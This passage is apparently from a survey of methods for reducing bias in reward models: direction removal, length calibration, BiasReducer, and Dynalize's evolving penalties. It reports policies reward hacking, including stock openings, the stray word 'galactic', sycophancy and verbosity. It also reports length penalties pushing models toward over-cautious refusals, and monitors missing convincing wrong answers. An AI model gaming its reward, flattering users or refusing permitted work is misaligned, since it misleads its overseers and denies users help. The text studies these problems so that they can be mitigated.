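In two dimensions, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), the dot product is 3 + 8 = 11, so h′ = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). The dot product of p and h′ is zero, so h′ has no component along the wordiness direction to affect the score. The rest of the reward model stays the same and needs no retraining.

On maths problems, this significantly reduced the bias both in the older reward model that favoured padding and in newer ones that penalised it, without lowering accuracy on concise answers. For hedging, Fein and colleagues built the direction from pairs of answers that differed only in a hedge. The edited reward models accepted hedges more readily but didn't always favour them. They scored the direct answer higher on questions they had ranked correctly without hedges, and the hedged answer higher on questions they had ranked wrongly.

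The method works best on biases that lie mostly along one direction, so it works less well on sycophancy and writing style, which don't. It also removes everything along that direction, including any useful information about quality. Whether this loss matters depends on which answers the reward model then selects.

### Subtracting the effect of length from the score

Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang and others proposed in 2025, adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model itself. Using a large collection of scored answers, it fits a smooth curve that predicts score from length, then subtracts the curve's prediction from each score, leaving the part that length doesn't predict.

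Fitting one curve of reward against length to answers from different questions can create a length bias. Suppose a question about a command gets answers of 100 and 200 words, both scoring 1, and a question about history gets answers of 500 and 600 words, both scoring 5. The reward model has no length bias on either question. But a straight line through the four points rises by about 0.9 points per 100 words, so subtracting it gives the shorter answer a higher score on both questions. This new bias matters whenever training compares answers to the same question.

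Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on the five reward models from Fein's audit. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each reward model picked the best. With calibration, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. But it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares.

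The table's first three numeric columns show the correlation among answers to the same prompt. The last two show how often a corrected reward model's choices beat the uncorrected one's, after adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Calibration | Direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
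| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made all three Skywork models prefer shorter answers instead of longer ones. The effect on win rates was small, and they stayed within 2 points of an even split. On school maths problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%, the largest change it caused there.

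Removing the direction did better than calibration on four of the five reward models. On the Allen Institute model it did worse, with a win rate of 46.2%, although it brought the correlation with length almost to zero. Either the edit removed something useful, or the reward model's choices shifted towards some other unwanted trait. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other traits here, so they can't tell which.

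The comparison isn't independent, because Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the direction-removal method. They ran calibration at one standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. They also built the length direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which is the same kind of comparison that best-of-N makes. Fitting the calibration curve within prompts too would make the test fairer.

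### Choosing the corrections for each data set

If the right correction depends on the answers, a developer might want to choose a new one for each data set. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this automatically. The method assumes that the reward model's last step is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, and edits only those weights.

The method first learns which patterns in h go with named traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy. It uses both natural differences between answers and rewrites that change one trait on purpose. For each trait it finds a direction C in which h varies along with the trait, and adjusts the weights:

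w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

At λ = 1 this has the same effect on the score as removing the direction C from h, so the edit itself is close to Fein's. The new parts are how BiasReducer chooses the edit's strength and the traits to edit. It sets λ to change the scores as much as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. For a new data set, it ranks the traits by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked edit, or several together.

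Applying several edits together raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead the reward model. Accuracy also rose by 18.0 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, two other tests of such biases. Any method that makes a reward model rely less on style has an advantage on these tests. On Arena-StyleConflict, the original Mistral reward model matched people's choices on only 20% of pairs, far below chance, because the test concentrates on cases where style conflicts with those choices. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection in ordinary cases, where style may be a useful clue.

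The method doesn't use human preferences from the new data set, so it will rank length high on the list of traits to correct even if longer answers there get higher rewards because they are better.

Liu and colleagues also used the original and edited versions of the Mistral reward model for best-of-N and for GRPO training with two small policies, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. With the edited rewards, the answers were less verbose and less sycophantic, and their quality was about the same. So correcting several biases at once can reduce two side effects. But ratings of quality, verbosity and sycophancy don't measure whether the policy's stated confidence moved further from its accuracy, as it did under the length penalty.

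### Penalties for new tricks as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, don't try to list the biases in advance. Their method, Dynalize, watches for them while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and can propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

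reward = r − 0.5 × (number of penalised habits in the answer)

A penalty stays on the list until no answer triggers it. The researchers, most of them at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks: replying to counselling patients, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and writing short stories. AI judges scored the results on outside benchmarks, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

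| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies opened with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With the penalties, the reward-model score was lower but the answers were better. Quality still fell slightly after its peak, so the method slowed reward hacking but didn't stop it. The model that proposed the penalties was also the main judge, but two other judges found the same pattern in the counselling conversations.

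In a follow-up experiment, Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the habits that Dynalize had found in counselling. They made about 15,000 new preference pairs in which an answer free of these habits beat an answer with at least one, added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a fixed test hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after). As before, a policy trained on the new reward model improved at first and then got worse, but the habits it exploited were mostly new.

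This is good evidence that fixing known flaws in a reward model doesn't prevent reward hacking. It is weaker evidence for substitution in the strict sense, because the new reward model may have had flaws that the old one lacked.

Evolving penalties have an advantage over a fixed test because they respond to the answers the policy is writing. But they can only penalise a habit if it appears in several answers and the monitoring model recognises it as a fault. Repeated openings are easy to spot, but a convincing argument for a wrong answer, like those in Wen's reading task, would be much harder to spot for a monitor that can't check the facts.

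The penalties could also cause false certainty. Of the 20 that Dynalize added for counselling, two target hedging. One penalises disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark" before an observation, and the other penalises questions softened with extra clauses. Both may improve a counsellor's style, but they also discourage the model from saying that it has only guessed at what a patient feels. The counselling benchmark rates clinical accuracy and natural communication, among other things, but it doesn't compare the model's certainty with how often it is right.

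### Trade-offs that involve refusal

A flat refusal is short, so a length penalty favours refusals over longer, helpful answers. At λ = 8 in Lamparth's formula, a helpful answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points and a refusal of 20 tokens loses 1.6. The helpful answer would earn the higher reward only if the reward model scored it more than 14.4 points above the refusal.

There is only limited evidence that correcting one side effect in training makes another worse. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miao and others used PPO with a length penalty on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusal. Miao and others showed this with examples but didn't compare refusal rates with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

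Training models not to guess can cause a similar problem. In both Shi's and Tan's experiments, some models correctly answered fewer of the answerable questions after this training, which leaves users without the right answer, as a refusal would.

There is better evidence that reducing over-refusal makes a model less safe than that it worsens the other side effects. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, cut needless refusals but let some unsafe answers through. Replacing one-line refusals with explanations and safe alternatives also tends to make answers longer, and a test that counts only refusals won't detect the added length. Lamparth and colleagues don't include refusal rates on harmless prompts in their recommended minimum set of measurements, but these rates would be easy to add to any test of a length correction.
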